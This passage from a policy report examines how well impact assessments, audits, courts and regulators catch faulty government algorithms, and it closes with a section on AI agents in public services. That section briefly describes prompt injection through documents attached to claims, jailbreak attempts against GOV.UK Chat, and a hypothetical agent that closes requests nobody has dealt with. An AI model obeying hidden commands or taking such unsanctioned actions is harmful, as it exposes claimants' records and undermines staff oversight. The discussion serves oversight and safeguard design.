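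Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account. It reports that in the city's final evaluation, the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of performance is easier to check because they published their code and the totals the city had calculated for them. However, the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Neither account had a good comparison group, because the model replaced the caseworkers' first look during the pilot and nobody knows how caseworkers would have sorted the same 1,600 applications.

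Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He had set the condition that the city be certain it could prevent unwanted discrimination, and it couldn't be. De Koning's team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Earlier in November, De Zwart had advised ending the project, partly because the city hadn't shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk. The alderman later told the city council that he would have found it hard to defend a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The council agreed to end the project in April 2024.

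The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to using caseworkers, who had shown bias against women and Dutch people in its own test. It promised a report on bias in their decisions, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times. Applicants no longer face the model's errors, but they may still face discrimination from caseworkers.

### What the paperwork and the tests each contributed

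Smart Check counts as a failure caught by assessment only if the assessment includes the bias tests and the pilot. Including them seems fair, since the city's register entry describes monitoring during the pilot as one of its measures against risk. But the written documents did not stop the model, as the city went ahead with a DPIA, a FRAIA and three expert approvals in place.

Measuring the models' results exposed problems that the documents could not have shown. Nobody reading a list of 15 inputs that excluded nationality could have known that the first model would wrongly flag non-Western applicants almost twice as often. Nor could anyone have predicted from the reweighting method that women would be worse off a year later. Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic fairness at Eindhoven, goes further, arguing in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that you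 can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred. Amsterdam's first test is a partial exception because it found a large disparity without putting any applicant under investigation. But the live pilot supports her view, since the model had looked fair by the city's measure until the city used it on new people.

Written review was still of some use. The Participation Council objected to the use of age as an input and got it removed before the first test, without needing an error rate. The requirement to rule out discrimination also made it harder to explain away a bad result, because the team knew the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias. The British welfare department, by contrast, found disparities in its model and kept using it.

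A stronger written review could also have improved the tests. Amsterdam had once used a scorecard that treated parenthood as a risk factor for fraud, and Rotterdam's model gave parents higher scores. A reviewer who listed the groups that earlier systems had singled out would have included parents in the tests. Amsterdam had the data to test for this, since it later ran the comparison for the journalists.

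The written record can also become misleading if nobody updates it. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, still contains two claims made before the pilot: that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it assesses applications better than staff do.

### Residents' objections in San José

Some objections can't be tested. In 2023 the city council of San José, California, told staff to evaluate whether object detection software could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city put cameras on a municipal vehicle and let companies use the images to train their software. The trained software could detect potholes and blocked bike lanes, but also tents and vehicles that people might be living in.

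The city's digital privacy office arranged for Data & Society, a research institute, to assess the pilot with residents. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) reports that many residents feared the city would use the software to punish people living in vehicles instead of helping them find housing. Residents wanted to know what the system was for and asked whether the city was doing enough about rising rents.

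An accuracy test wouldn't have answered those questions. If the city meant to tow the vehicles, software that found all of them would have been worse for the people inside than software that missed half. Amsterdam's clients' council had raised a similar objection when it asked whether the city should score applicants at all.

While the assessment was under way, the *Guardian* put the pilot on its front page, and a public outcry followed. The city dropped the search for tents and lived-in vehicles and concentrated on road safety. Young and Kneese, who worked on the assessment, give the article most of the credit for the change. But residents had named road safety as a priority during the assessment, so that work probably influenced the city's new focus. City staff told the researchers that publishing the assessment earlier could have addressed some of the concerns in the article.

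This is hard to call a catch in the same sense as Smart Check, because nobody established that the software gave wrong or unlawful results. The assessment identified a use that residents thought was harmful, and the city limited the system mainly because of the press.

### Could an ordinary agency do the same?

Amsterdam is unusual among cities. It launched one of the world's first public algorithm registers in 2019 and adopted a framework for governing algorithms in 2020, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026). It had its own data scientists and could spend half a million euros on a model it might never use. Officials also knew that outsiders might publish whatever they found, because Lighthouse Reports had requested the code and documents in January 2023, before the pilot began.

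Utrecht, one of the largest Dutch cities, also has rules for algorithms but hasn't followed through on them as Amsterdam did. In Gemeente Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025), the city's audit office found that staff applied the internal guidelines inconsistently and mostly didn't monitor or follow up on the risks of algorithms. It recommended making the city's ethics assessments less optional.

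Even Amsterdam may not examine all its systems as closely as it examined Smart Check, so the Smart Check record can't be taken as the city's normal practice. Since July 2025, the city has used a tool to select low-income residents who qualify for tax relief. The Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* entry lists only a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), although helping people get tax relief is less risky than investigating them. The Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* page includes a face comparison tool that the city already uses and classes as "impactful". Its field for impact assessments is blank, though that doesn't prove that nobody did one.

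The first bias test would be the easiest part to copy. An agency needs a trained model, a year of old applications and investigators with time to recheck the applications the model flags. The test puts no applicant at risk. Also rechecking a random sample of unflagged applications would show what the model misses. The agency can use the same files to check its caseworkers. Money isn't always the obstacle, since Rotterdam had already written a bias check but never ran it.

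A live pilot is harder for a small agency because it has too few applicants. A town with a twentieth of Amsterdam's applications would have scored about 80 applications in the same period. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of those applicants, that would be four people, too few to show whether the model is biased.

Straatman and colleagues suggest that municipalities using the same algorithm might share all or part of a FRAIA. Sharing test data would probably help more. Each municipality would still need to monitor its own results, because a model that looked fair on one year's applicants in Amsterdam did not look fair on the next year's.

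## Who checks the assessments and what stops a faulty system

Amsterdam's alderman had the power to stop Smart Check and used it, while the Swedish inspectors who found bias in the parental benefit model could only report it. The fourth term in the formula, P(acted on | identified), depends heavily on whether the people who examine a system can stop it. Several people may examine a government system or its assessment: the official who signs it off, an outside expert, the data protection regulator, a national auditor and, if somebody sues, a judge. Those with the power to block a launch tend to see less of the system than the others do.

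### Sign-off inside the agency

The official who approves a system can refuse to launch it without a court order or proof that it is illegal. But that official mostly sees what the project team has written, and often runs the programme that the software would help. In the Canadian housing example, the assistant deputy minister who considers the peer review also wants the fraud score. An official in that position might still refuse, but the public would rarely hear about it. US agencies retired several high-impact systems around the 2026 deadline, and their inventories rarely include the reasons.

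### Canada's peer review

Under the Government of Canada's guide, peer reviewers should receive the source code, evidence of bias testing, and details of the data's origin and the arrangements for appeals. They should also have access to the model where possible. Reviewers need at least five years of relevant experience, or a suitable mix of education and experience, and can come from another government body, a university, a non-profit or a private company.

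A good reviewer with this material could find the fault in the housing score without running the model by asking how investigators had chosen whom to check.

Reviewers can't stop a launch. After they deliver their report, the department decides whether to go ahead. The department also doesn't have to publish its response, so readers may learn that a reviewer recommended another bias test but not whether the department ran it.

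The department also chooses the reviewer and may pay them. The government lists payment as a possible conflict of interest and warns that departments reviewing each other's work could look biased, but it leaves the department to assess and manage any conflict. A reviewer also needs to see a nearly finished system, and by the time one exists, the department has usually spent most of the development budget.

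The government doesn't appear to publish how many reviews departments have completed, or how many of those reviews delayed or changed a system. Level I systems don't need a review, so there may well be fewer reviews than published assessments, of which there are at least 28.

### Prior consultation with the regulator

European data protection regulators can block a system's launch by banning it from processing personal data. Under Article 36 of the GDPR, an agency must consult the regulator before processing begins if its DPIA shows that a high risk would remain despite the planned safeguards. The regulator has up to eight weeks to give written advice, or 14 weeks in complex cases.

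However, the agency itself judges how much risk remains. Sweden's benefits agency believed that a wrong flag does no harm if a person makes the final decision. An official who believed this would see no high risk, and so no reason to consult the regulator. An agency that sends a DPIA to the regulator has to state that its own safeguards are inadequate, much as a US agency has to admit to a gap to use a waiver.

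Regulators can also step in after launch, as the Dutch regulator did over the childcare benefits model. The tax office stopped using the model in July 2020 because it didn't comply with the GDPR, according to *Algoritmes getoetst*, a 2022 report by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer). Among other problems, the office had not adequately described the privacy risks and its safeguards in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The duty to assess therefore gave officials one legal reason to stop a harmful system, but only after years of use.

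### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) is the best benchmark for what outsiders find when they examine government algorithms directly. The auditors tested nine algorithms, each from a different organisation. They looked for algorithms with a large effect on people or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use, and included only those in current use.

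They scored each algorithm on 12 main elements in four groups:

- **Governance:** responsibilities, weighing of risks, control over outsourced work, and monitoring.
- **Model and data:** bias in the model and bias in the data.
- **Privacy:** the DPIA, collecting no more data than necessary, and a privacy policy.
- **IT management:** control over access, control over changes, and backups.

An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on even one of the elements that applied to it.

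| Organisation | What the algorithm does | DPIA | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helps decide whether someone is medically fit to drive | Yes | Passed | None |
| Fines collection agency | Matches traffic fines to names and addresses | Yes | Passed | None |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks benefit payments | Yes | Passed | None |
| Enterprise agency | Helps award Covid-19 support to businesses | Yes | Failed | IT management |
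| Tax office, benefits department | Helps award rent benefit | Yes | Failed | IT management |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess state pension claims | Yes | Failed | IT management |
| Justice ministry, migration directorate | Checks whether foreign nationals are already registered | Yes | Failed | Little control over outsourced work |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photos | No | Failed | Could not verify the supplier's software |
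| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | No | Failed | No check for bias |

Seven of the nine organisations had done a DPIA, and four of those seven still failed. Three of the four fell short mainly on IT management, because they couldn't show that only the right staff could see or change the algorithm and its data. So a completed assessment can leave serious weaknesses in place. But the table can't show whether DPIAs improve systems, because the auditors counted a missing DPIA against an organisation.

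The auditors saw the models and could explain in outline how most of them worked, but they did not publish error rates. In most cases, the organisations had not checked for bias, so the auditors couldn't rule out that some algorithms disadvantaged particular groups. The result of six out of nine therefore measures poor control rather than wrong decisions, since an agency with weak password security might still calculate every pension correctly.

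Outsourcing can leave an agency without the information an assessment requires. An external supplier, for example, developed and managed the passport photo software under a contract without clear terms, and the identity office didn't know which characteristics the software used. Nobody in the office could have answered an assessment question about whether the software rejected photos of some groups more often.

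Two of the algorithms that the auditors first selected were no longer in use. One was the childcare benefits model. The other was piloted in 2019 to detect misuse of personal care budgets. The pilot's results were promising, but the health minister stopped the project because using the algorithm nationwide would have required a change in the law. The Australian government had also received a legal warning about Robodebt, but it went ahead. The Dutch minister's decision is close to a catch, although the auditors don't mention an impact assessment as the reason.

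### What happened to the six that failed

The auditors couldn't switch off any of the algorithms. The state secretary for digitalisation asked each organisation to have its chief information officer and its data protection or privacy officer decide whether it could responsibly keep using the algorithm while staff fixed the faults. Based on their answers, she was satisfied that all six algorithms could stay in use for now.

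Some of these clearances were probably right, since an agency can repair its access controls without halting pensions. But officers of the organisations that had just failed the audit cleared all six algorithms, including software whose workings the organisation couldn't check. That suggests internal sign-off does little to stop a faulty system once it is running.

The identity office accepted the findings and drew up the missing DPIA, it said in its reply to the Algemene Rekenkamer (2022). The police did not accept theirs. They had concluded that their forecasting system didn't meet the legal conditions for a compulsory DPIA, according to answers to the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. The same answers include the objection that the auditors had applied the GDPR, although police data falls under a separate law. After the audit, every local police team still had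 access to the forecasts, according to other answers to the Tweede Kamer.

The police may have been right about the law, but that wouldn't answer the auditors' other criticism, that a forecast built on past crime data can repeat the effects of past policing. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying.

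The Dutch justice ministry responded similarly in 2020, when researchers warned that Oxrec, an algorithm that estimates the risk of reoffending, used postcodes in a way that could lead indirectly to ethnic profiling. The ministry took the warning "very seriously" but thought there was enough scientific evidence to treat neighbourhood and income as relevant, Dutch News (2026) reports. By 2026, an official couldn't rule out that the system had led to people leaving jail too early or getting longer sentences, though she thought it very unlikely. Both sides in 2020 had reasonable arguments, but they would have learned more by comparing the tool's errors across ethnic groups than by arguing over whether postcodes were relevant.

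### Bridges: a DPIA that one court accepted and another rejected

Courts can order a government to stop using a system, but only if somebody sues, which usually happens after the system is in use. The leading British case concerned live facial recognition by South Wales Police, who pointed cameras at crowds and used software to compare each face with a watchlist and discard those that didn't match. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged two deployments in Cardiff, in December 2017 and March 2018, and the system's continuing use.

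South Wales Police had done a data protection impact assessment of its use of facial recognition. In 2019 the lower court decided that the assessment "just about passed muster", in the words of *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal*, a post on the legal blog Panopticon. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* that the same assessment was deficient.

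The judges faulted the DPIA because the force had assumed its use of the cameras was lawful. They found that it wasn't, because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had therefore not properly assessed the risks to people's rights or the measures needed to deal with them. The judges rejected some other criticisms of the DPIA because the force had discussed the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and stated openly that it meant to "process as many individuals as possible".

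The barrister for the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, made broader criticisms, arguing that the DPIA didn't address possible racial and gender bias, or the risk that a false match would lead police to stop an innocent person. The judges held that these points fell outside the grounds of appeal, so the ruling doesn't establish that a DPIA must include a bias test.

The judges dealt with bias under a different law, the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect groups such as women and ethnic minorities. The barrister Hugh Tomlinson (2020), in *Case Law, R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable*, notes that the force also breached this duty. It had never satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. A public body that relies on a supplier's assurances could fail in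 the same way.

The judgment came more than two and a half years after the first of the two deployments. Two courts read the same DPIA and disagreed about whether it was adequate, which shows how hard it is to judge an assessment by reading it. The appeal judges reached their view by first finding a fault in the system's legal basis and then returning to the DPIA. A police force with tighter rules on watchlists and locations might satisfy the same test without measuring how often its software was wrong.

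### SyRI: the state would not show the court its model

SyRI was a Dutch system for detecting welfare, tax and labour fraud. Legislation from 2014 let the government combine up to 17 categories of data from bodies including the tax office, municipalities and benefit agencies. A risk model then flagged people for possible investigation. The risk reports could stay in a register for two years, and the government had no duty to tell the people concerned. A group of civil society organisations led by the NJCM, a Dutch association of human rights lawyers, sued the state.

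The state described the model as a simple decision tree that compared existing records. The Hague District Court (2020) couldn't check this because the state refused to disclose the model or its risk indicators. The state argued that people could change their behaviour if they knew what the system flagged.

The court agreed that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion into private life, and it didn't require proof that SyRI worked. But it held that the legislation had too few safeguards and breached Article 8. The court's summary, Rechtspraak's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, describes the use of SyRI as insufficiently transparent and verifiable. The judgment was one of the first to halt an automated welfare system under Article 8, according to *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, a study of the case.

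Secrecy helped to end SyRI, although it usually protects a system from scrutiny. An assessment that only officials could read would not have helped the state much, because the judges wanted something they could verify. The ruling does not establish whether SyRI wrongly flagged anyone, or how many people, because nobody outside the government could test the system.

### What ended 61 cancelled systems

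Individual cases can't show how common each route is. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, collected 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. They recorded every factor that seemed to have influenced each decision, on average about 2.4 per system:

| Factor | Systems | Share of the 61 |
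|---|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical review by an official body | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 | 10% |
| Other | 5 | 8% |
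| Supplier withdrew the system | 3 | 5% |

Impact assessments don't appear in the list. They may still have helped stop a system by prompting some of the government's own doubts about effectiveness or fairness. Redden and colleagues finished their main research in September 2020, only five months after Canada's directive became binding for new systems, so assessments under it had little time to lead to a cancellation. They also found their cases by asking experts and searching public documents, so they would have missed a project that officials quietly dropped after completing an assessment.

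Courts also played a smaller part than the table suggests. Nine of the 19 legal actions were city council bans on facial recognition or predictive policing, so at most ten were lawsuits or formal complaints. Almost all of the 12 systems that had an official review also had critical press coverage.

Eighteen of the 61 decisions were bans or moratoriums that Redden and colleagues classed as pre-emptive. Governments stopped most of the other 43 systems late: 31 (72%) after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. Some systems stayed in use despite repeated warnings. Michigan's automated unemployment fraud system wrongly accused thousands of people and ran from 2013 to 2015 despite official reviews, press coverage and lawsuits.

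The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited independent researchers to evaluate PRECOBS, a system for predicting burglaries, while the police were still trying it out. The researchers' review informed the state's decision not to adopt the system. They could study what had happened when the police used PRECOBS, so the evaluation was closer to Amsterdam's pilot than to a questionnaire.

Redden and colleagues nonetheless recommend compulsory equality impact assessments before launch. They also want agencies to explain publicly how they have dealt with the failures of similar systems elsewhere. This requirement would be a practical addition to most assessment forms. For example, a team proposing another welfare fraud score would have to say what it had learned from Rotterdam and Michigan.

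### Whether assessments change institutions

Assessments might be worth having even if they seldom stop a particular system. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, law professor Andrew Selbst gives them two aims: to make developers consider harm early, and to create a record of their decisions that regulators can learn from. He expects the first aim to be difficult to achieve initially, because only the developers have the necessary knowledge and regulators have to rely on their cooperation. Companies have reasons to hold back, since a frank note about a possible harm can become evidence against them in court, and fixing the problem costs money.

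Selbst thinks the records are more promising because they can be useful even if compliance is patchy. A regulator that receives many imperfect accounts of how companies build and test their systems can still learn which decisions lead to problems and write better rules. Over time, he argues, documenting and discussing social effects could become a normal part of developers' work, so they would need less pressure to do it. He therefore wants the rules to fit the way developers already work, including the documentation standards that researchers in the field have begun to create.

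Selbst writes about private companies and says that public bodies need a separate analysis. Agencies are under pressure to meet deadlines, deliver promised savings and avoid embarrassing ministers, though they have no shareholders. The second aim also depends on somebody reading the records. Canadian immigration lawyers read the published ones, but US agencies don't have to publish theirs.

Critics reply that institutions may reshape the assessment to fit how they already work. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that many American employers responded to civil rights law by adopting policies and complaint procedures that looked like compliance, whether or not they reduced discrimination. Judges came to accept such procedures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. The legal scholar Ari Waldman has made a similar argument about corporate privacy compliance. On this view, a completed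 AIA could even do harm by giving an agency a document to point to when somebody complains.

The evidence from Canada is mixed. The officials who run the scheme say that assessments have improved, but the employment department's team pasted the same paragraph into six answers. The scheme is less than seven years old, so it has had little time to change the culture, and much less than older duties have had.

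### Environmental and privacy assessments

The oldest of these is the American requirement that agencies assess environmental effects. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor studied this requirement at the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. He found that it could change projects. Agencies had to hire environmental specialists to write the studies, and the specialists had influence over their colleagues because outside groups could challenge a poor study in court.

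This supports Selbst's idea that assessments work by changing institutions. But the change depended on agencies having to publish their environmental studies, and on judges being able to hold up a project until its study was adequate. Judges couldn't make an agency choose the less harmful option, but delays are expensive, so agencies had a reason to listen to their own specialists. A US agency that writes a poor AI impact assessment doesn't face the same threat of delay, because M-25-21 gives the public no right to sue.

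How seriously a department takes a privacy assessment can depend heavily on its staff. In a 2008 article, Berkeley scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan compared two American departments that planned to put radio chips in travel documents. The 2002 law on privacy impact assessments applied to both, but the Department of Homeland Security considered privacy more seriously than the State Department did. Bamberger and Mulligan attributed much of the difference to Homeland Security's privacy office, which had expert staff and a senior official in charge. Two departments are a small sample, but the law they shared can't explain the difference.

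The 2002 law still applies when agencies develop or buy AI that handles identifiable personal information, but their long experience with the form hasn't fully prepared them for AI. GAO reported in March 2026 that the White House's AI guidance didn't specify the known privacy risks agencies should consider and didn't fully address eight of the ten practical challenges GAO drew from a panel of experts.

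### Australia's office for checking policy assessments

Australia has gone further than most countries in creating an official body to check assessments. Its government has examined the effects of proposed regulation since 1985, and departments must now write an impact analysis for policies with more than minor effects. The Office of Impact Analysis, a 16-person branch of the prime minister's department, decides which proposals need an analysis and rates the quality of each one. It made about 3,800 decisions on whether an analysis was needed in the two years to June 2024, according to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO).

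This fixes one weakness of the American and Canadian AI rules, which let the agency that wants a system decide whether the system needs an assessment. But exemptions remained common, and because of them the office assessed no analysis for 28% of the policies with more than minor effects. When the department reviewed its standing exemptions in 2024, it found that 12% should already have ended.

The office can rate an analysis as insufficient, but it can't veto the policy. Ministers receive the rating with the proposal and can go ahead anyway. One of the 70 analyses the office rated over the two years was insufficient because the government had announced the policy before the analysis was complete. Departments could ask for an early assessment of a draft, which improved quality, but relatively few did.

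The auditors judged the scheme "largely effective" but were less satisfied with the office's independence. The office belongs to a department that serves the prime minister, and that department had not clearly explained how it protected the office from political pressure. The auditors also noted that departments sometimes pay consultants to write the analysis, which may keep their own staff from learning how to do it. This is a problem for Selbst's theory, since an institution is unlikely to change much if outsiders do its analysis.

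Follow-up was weak too. Some policies need a review after they take effect, and in October 2024 five of the 17 required reviews were overdue, one since 2013. The department had surveyed officials about whether the scheme improved their work, but almost 40 years after the first version of the scheme, the department had no overall plan for evaluating whether impact analysis achieves its objectives.

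## What the record suggests for AI agents in government

Most of the software that courts and auditors have examined produced a score, a match or a sorted list, which an official or another program then acted on. An AI agent takes the action itself, planning and carrying out several steps with limited human direction and using tools such as email, databases or a payment system. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* illustrates four levels of autonomy with the example of arranging a meeting. At the first level, the software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the second, it drafts an invitation for approval. At the third, it books the meeting and reports what it did. At the fourth, it also watches for changes and reschedules within set limits.

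No court or auditor appears to have published findings about a government AI agent that failed. We therefore have to infer how well impact assessments will work for agents mostly from older systems.

### Agents on trial in 2026

The UK government is developing an agent for GOV.UK, its main website, with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, a government press release from August 2025, describes an agent that could fill in forms, complete applications and book appointments. Someone moving house might ask it to change the address on their driving licence and register them with a new doctor. Anthropic says the agent will guide people through government processes as well as answer questions. The Decoder's *UK government taps Anthropic AI to help citizens find jobs* reports that users can opt out at any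 time. The project is starting with jobseekers, and a national launch is possible from late 2027. The government promises to evaluate the project before each new stage, but the press release doesn't mention an impact assessment.

Officials have published more about GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions from official guidance and doesn't yet take actions for users. In two pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it about 26,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Its accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Unlike most published impact assessments, the post gives sample sizes and methods, but it doesn't break down the errors by who received them. The Government Digital Service is also experimenting with agents, and *Hello from GOV.UK AI Studio* describes prototypes that connect directly to government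 systems.

South Korea's plan is larger. Nam (2026), in *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*, reported that public testing of the agents would begin in October and that every citizen would have access by the end of the year. People will be able to message, call or text the agents to ask them to make reservations and payments. Three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, will operate the service.

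The US health department and the state of Missouri are among the first to test Google's Gemini for government services. The trial began in October 2026 and leaves consequential decisions to agency staff, according to EconoTimes' *Google Starts Private Preview of AI Service for Select U.S. Agencies*.

No impact assessment of any of these services appears to be public. Unpublished ones may exist, because neither British nor American rules require publication. A limited federal pilot can also be exempt.

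### Many small steps and no single decision

Suppose the Canadian department replaces its housing benefit score with an agent that prepares new claims. The agent reads the application, looks up tax records, asks the claimant for missing documents, puts the claim in a fast or slow queue, and writes a summary. An officer reads the summary and decides the claim.

A US agency with the same agent would have to decide whether the agent's output is a principal basis for the decision. Vought tells agencies to evaluate the AI's specific output, and a footnote in his memorandum says that AI can be part of a decision process in a high-impact category without being high-impact itself. An agency could therefore look at the agent's requests, searches and summaries one at a time and conclude that none of them is a principal basis for the decision, although together they determine what the officer knows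 about the claim.

Errors also accumulate across steps. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent takes 20 steps on each claim and gets each step right 99% of the time, and that its errors are independent. Then about 82% of claims (0.99^20) will be free of errors. An assessment of any one step would find a 1% error rate, even though 18% of claims contained a mistake.

The memorandum doesn't require agencies to split an agent up like this. It covers actions as well as decisions, and an agency can rate a system that a person oversees as high-impact. It also lists the ability to apply for critical benefits among the purposes it presumes to be high-impact. An agency that treated the whole sequence as one use would probably assess it. But agencies have already used the principal-basis test to remove the high-impact label from older systems, so some will probably do the same with agents.

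Canada's directive fits better because it covers software that assists an official's judgement. It fits less well when the agent works for the citizen. If an agent enters the wrong income on someone's application, the benefits office may correctly apply the law to a false figure, and the agent has made no administrative decision. The UK's DPIA duty could still apply, since it depends on the risk from using personal data.

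Agencies may also receive some AI agents that they didn't ask for. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases of AI at four US agencies. One agency, the General Services Administration, bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that the agency hadn't requested. A vendor could similarly add an agent to office software after an agency had decided that the software didn't need an assessment.

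### Models that change after approval

It is harder to assess an agent on time when it keeps changing. Most agents rely on a general-purpose model that a supplier trains and regularly replaces. The Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat so that it could move to new models as they appear, and regards these upgrades as part of running the service. Better models account for some of the improvement in accuracy from 76% to 90%, which is a good reason to upgrade.

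A new model can also be worse in ways that an accuracy score doesn't measure. The Government Digital Service reports that the latest models were more powerful than earlier versions but slower. Users notice slow answers straight away, but an agency might find out only through testing that a new model skips steps or chooses the wrong tool more often. An agency therefore shouldn't assume that an assessment of one model applies to the next.

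Official rules are vague about whether changing an agent's model requires a reassessment. The Canadian guide calls for one if the agent's tools, data sources, permissions or scope change, but doesn't list a new model. The American memorandum requires agencies to plan for reassessment after a "significant modification", meaning a change that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. That could cover a new model, but an agency can't tell whether the earlier evaluations are misleading until it tests the new model. An agency that doesn't test may therefore never find out that it should have reassessed.

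Testing is also hard to arrange. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI don't exist yet. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy generative AI that helped communities plan for disasters, because a new contract would have taken too long. As a result, it couldn't require the vendor to test the system after the award. An agency with a similar contract would have trouble getting a new model tested.

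Another FEMA tool assessed damage to buildings from aerial images. Staff found that it had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record, and FEMA continued with that vendor for another 12 months. By February 2026 FEMA had retired both tools. GAO didn't choose its 13 cases to be representative, and neither FEMA tool was an agent, so the two FEMA cases show only how a contract or a missing record can hinder testing.

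GSA sets a better example. It runs a platform that gives agencies access to several companies' chatbots, and it tests the leading models the same way over time. Officials do this partly to see whether new versions are worth their higher prices, but an agency could use the same routine to check whether a new version is safe.

### Actions that a form leaves out

Even an assessment of the current model may not identify the fault. The housing score is a single number, and a team can describe on a form what officers will do with it. An agent that takes five steps and can use any of ten tools at each step could follow 100,000 (10^5) different sequences. Most of these would be harmless or pointless, but no team could write about each one. With four tools, there would be 1,024. Removing tools is therefore likely to prevent more harm than adding questions to the form.

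The Canadian guide calls this "bounded autonomy". It recommends that an agent only be able to read and draft by default, and that departments add the power to send or update something only for the step that needs it. Users should see a short list of what the agent can and can't do.

Limits on an agent's permissions can fail too, as one of the guide's hypothetical examples shows. An agent drafts replies to the public and sorts their requests. The department's ticketing system automatically closes a request after certain kinds of reply, so during a busy period the agent starts closing requests that nobody has dealt with. Even in the government's own good-practice version of the example, where the agent can't change a request's status, it still triggers closures, and staff reopen the cases after an alert. A questionnaire about the agent would probably not have revealed the problem, because it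 came from how two programs interacted, as it did in ArriveCAN.

Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides a command in a document the agent is only supposed to read, such as a letter attached to a benefit claim, and the agent obeys it. A scoring model has no equivalent weakness. During its pilots, GOV.UK Chat blocked all 508 attempts by users to trick it into giving inappropriate or harmful answers. If those were a random sample of all such attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, and attackers learn from their failures. A successful attack on an agent with access to case files could release someone's records, which is more serious than the bad answer it would produce from an assistant that only answers questions.

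If a department uses several agents together, one could pass a wrong figure to the next, which could treat it as correct. An assessment that covered each agent separately might miss this. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Monitor*, part of the government's technical standard for agents, requires agencies to monitor each agent and the system as a whole. It suggests watching for conflicts between agents and tracking the sequence of their actions.

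### How far a fault spreads before a review

Suppose the housing department's agent handles 200,000 cases a month and develops a fault that affects 0.5% of them, or 1,000 people. If the next scheduled review is a year away, the fault could affect 12,000 people by then.

The ArriveCAN fault affected the same share of submissions, so the same sample size would work here. Reviewing 600 random cases a month would give the department about a 95% chance each month of seeing the fault at least once. The sample would include three affected cases on average, and its size would hardly have to increase if the caseload grew. At 15 minutes a case, the review would take 150 hours a month, or about one full-time reviewer.

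If the reviewers failed to recognise the fault half the times they saw it, the monthly chance of finding it would fall to 78%. They would also be likely to find it sooner if they spread their checks across the month. If they checked 150 cases at the end of each week, they would have a 53% chance of finding the fault in the first week, after about 250 people had been affected, and a 78% chance within two weeks. On average, about 470 people would be affected before the reviewers first saw the fault, compared with about 1,050 if they checked all 600 cases at the end of the month.

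Random samples are less useful for rare faults. If the fault affected 100 people a month, a sample of 600 would have a 26% chance of including at least one of them, and the department would need to review about 6,000 cases to reach 95%. It would probably learn more from complaints, reversed payments and cases where the agent repeatedly failed to complete a step.

A person could instead approve every action before it takes effect. The Canadian guide recommends a check before an agent sends, spends or changes anything, unless the likely impact is low and staff could easily reverse the action. If every case needed one approval and each took a minute, 200,000 cases a month would take about 3,300 hours, or 22 full-time staff. Those staff would soon be under pressure to approve cases without checking them properly. The guide warns about this approval fatigue and recommends that departments plan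 for it.

Once a fault is found, somebody also has to stop the agent. The guide calls for a "kill switch" outside the agent and a log that the agent can't alter. Australia's standard lets authorised staff adjust, pause or stop an agent, according to the Digital Transformation Agency (2026). A switch can stop an agent within seconds, but the older record suggests that deciding to stop it often takes longer. Sweden's benefits agency kept its model for seven years after inspectors found that the model treated people unequally, even though nothing technical prevented the agency from switching it off.

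### The case that agents are easier to check than caseworkers

A department that replaces caseworkers with an agent might detect unfair treatment more easily. Caseworkers rarely record every document they open or every reason for a choice, but an agent can record each step automatically. The department can also rerun the same case any number of times.

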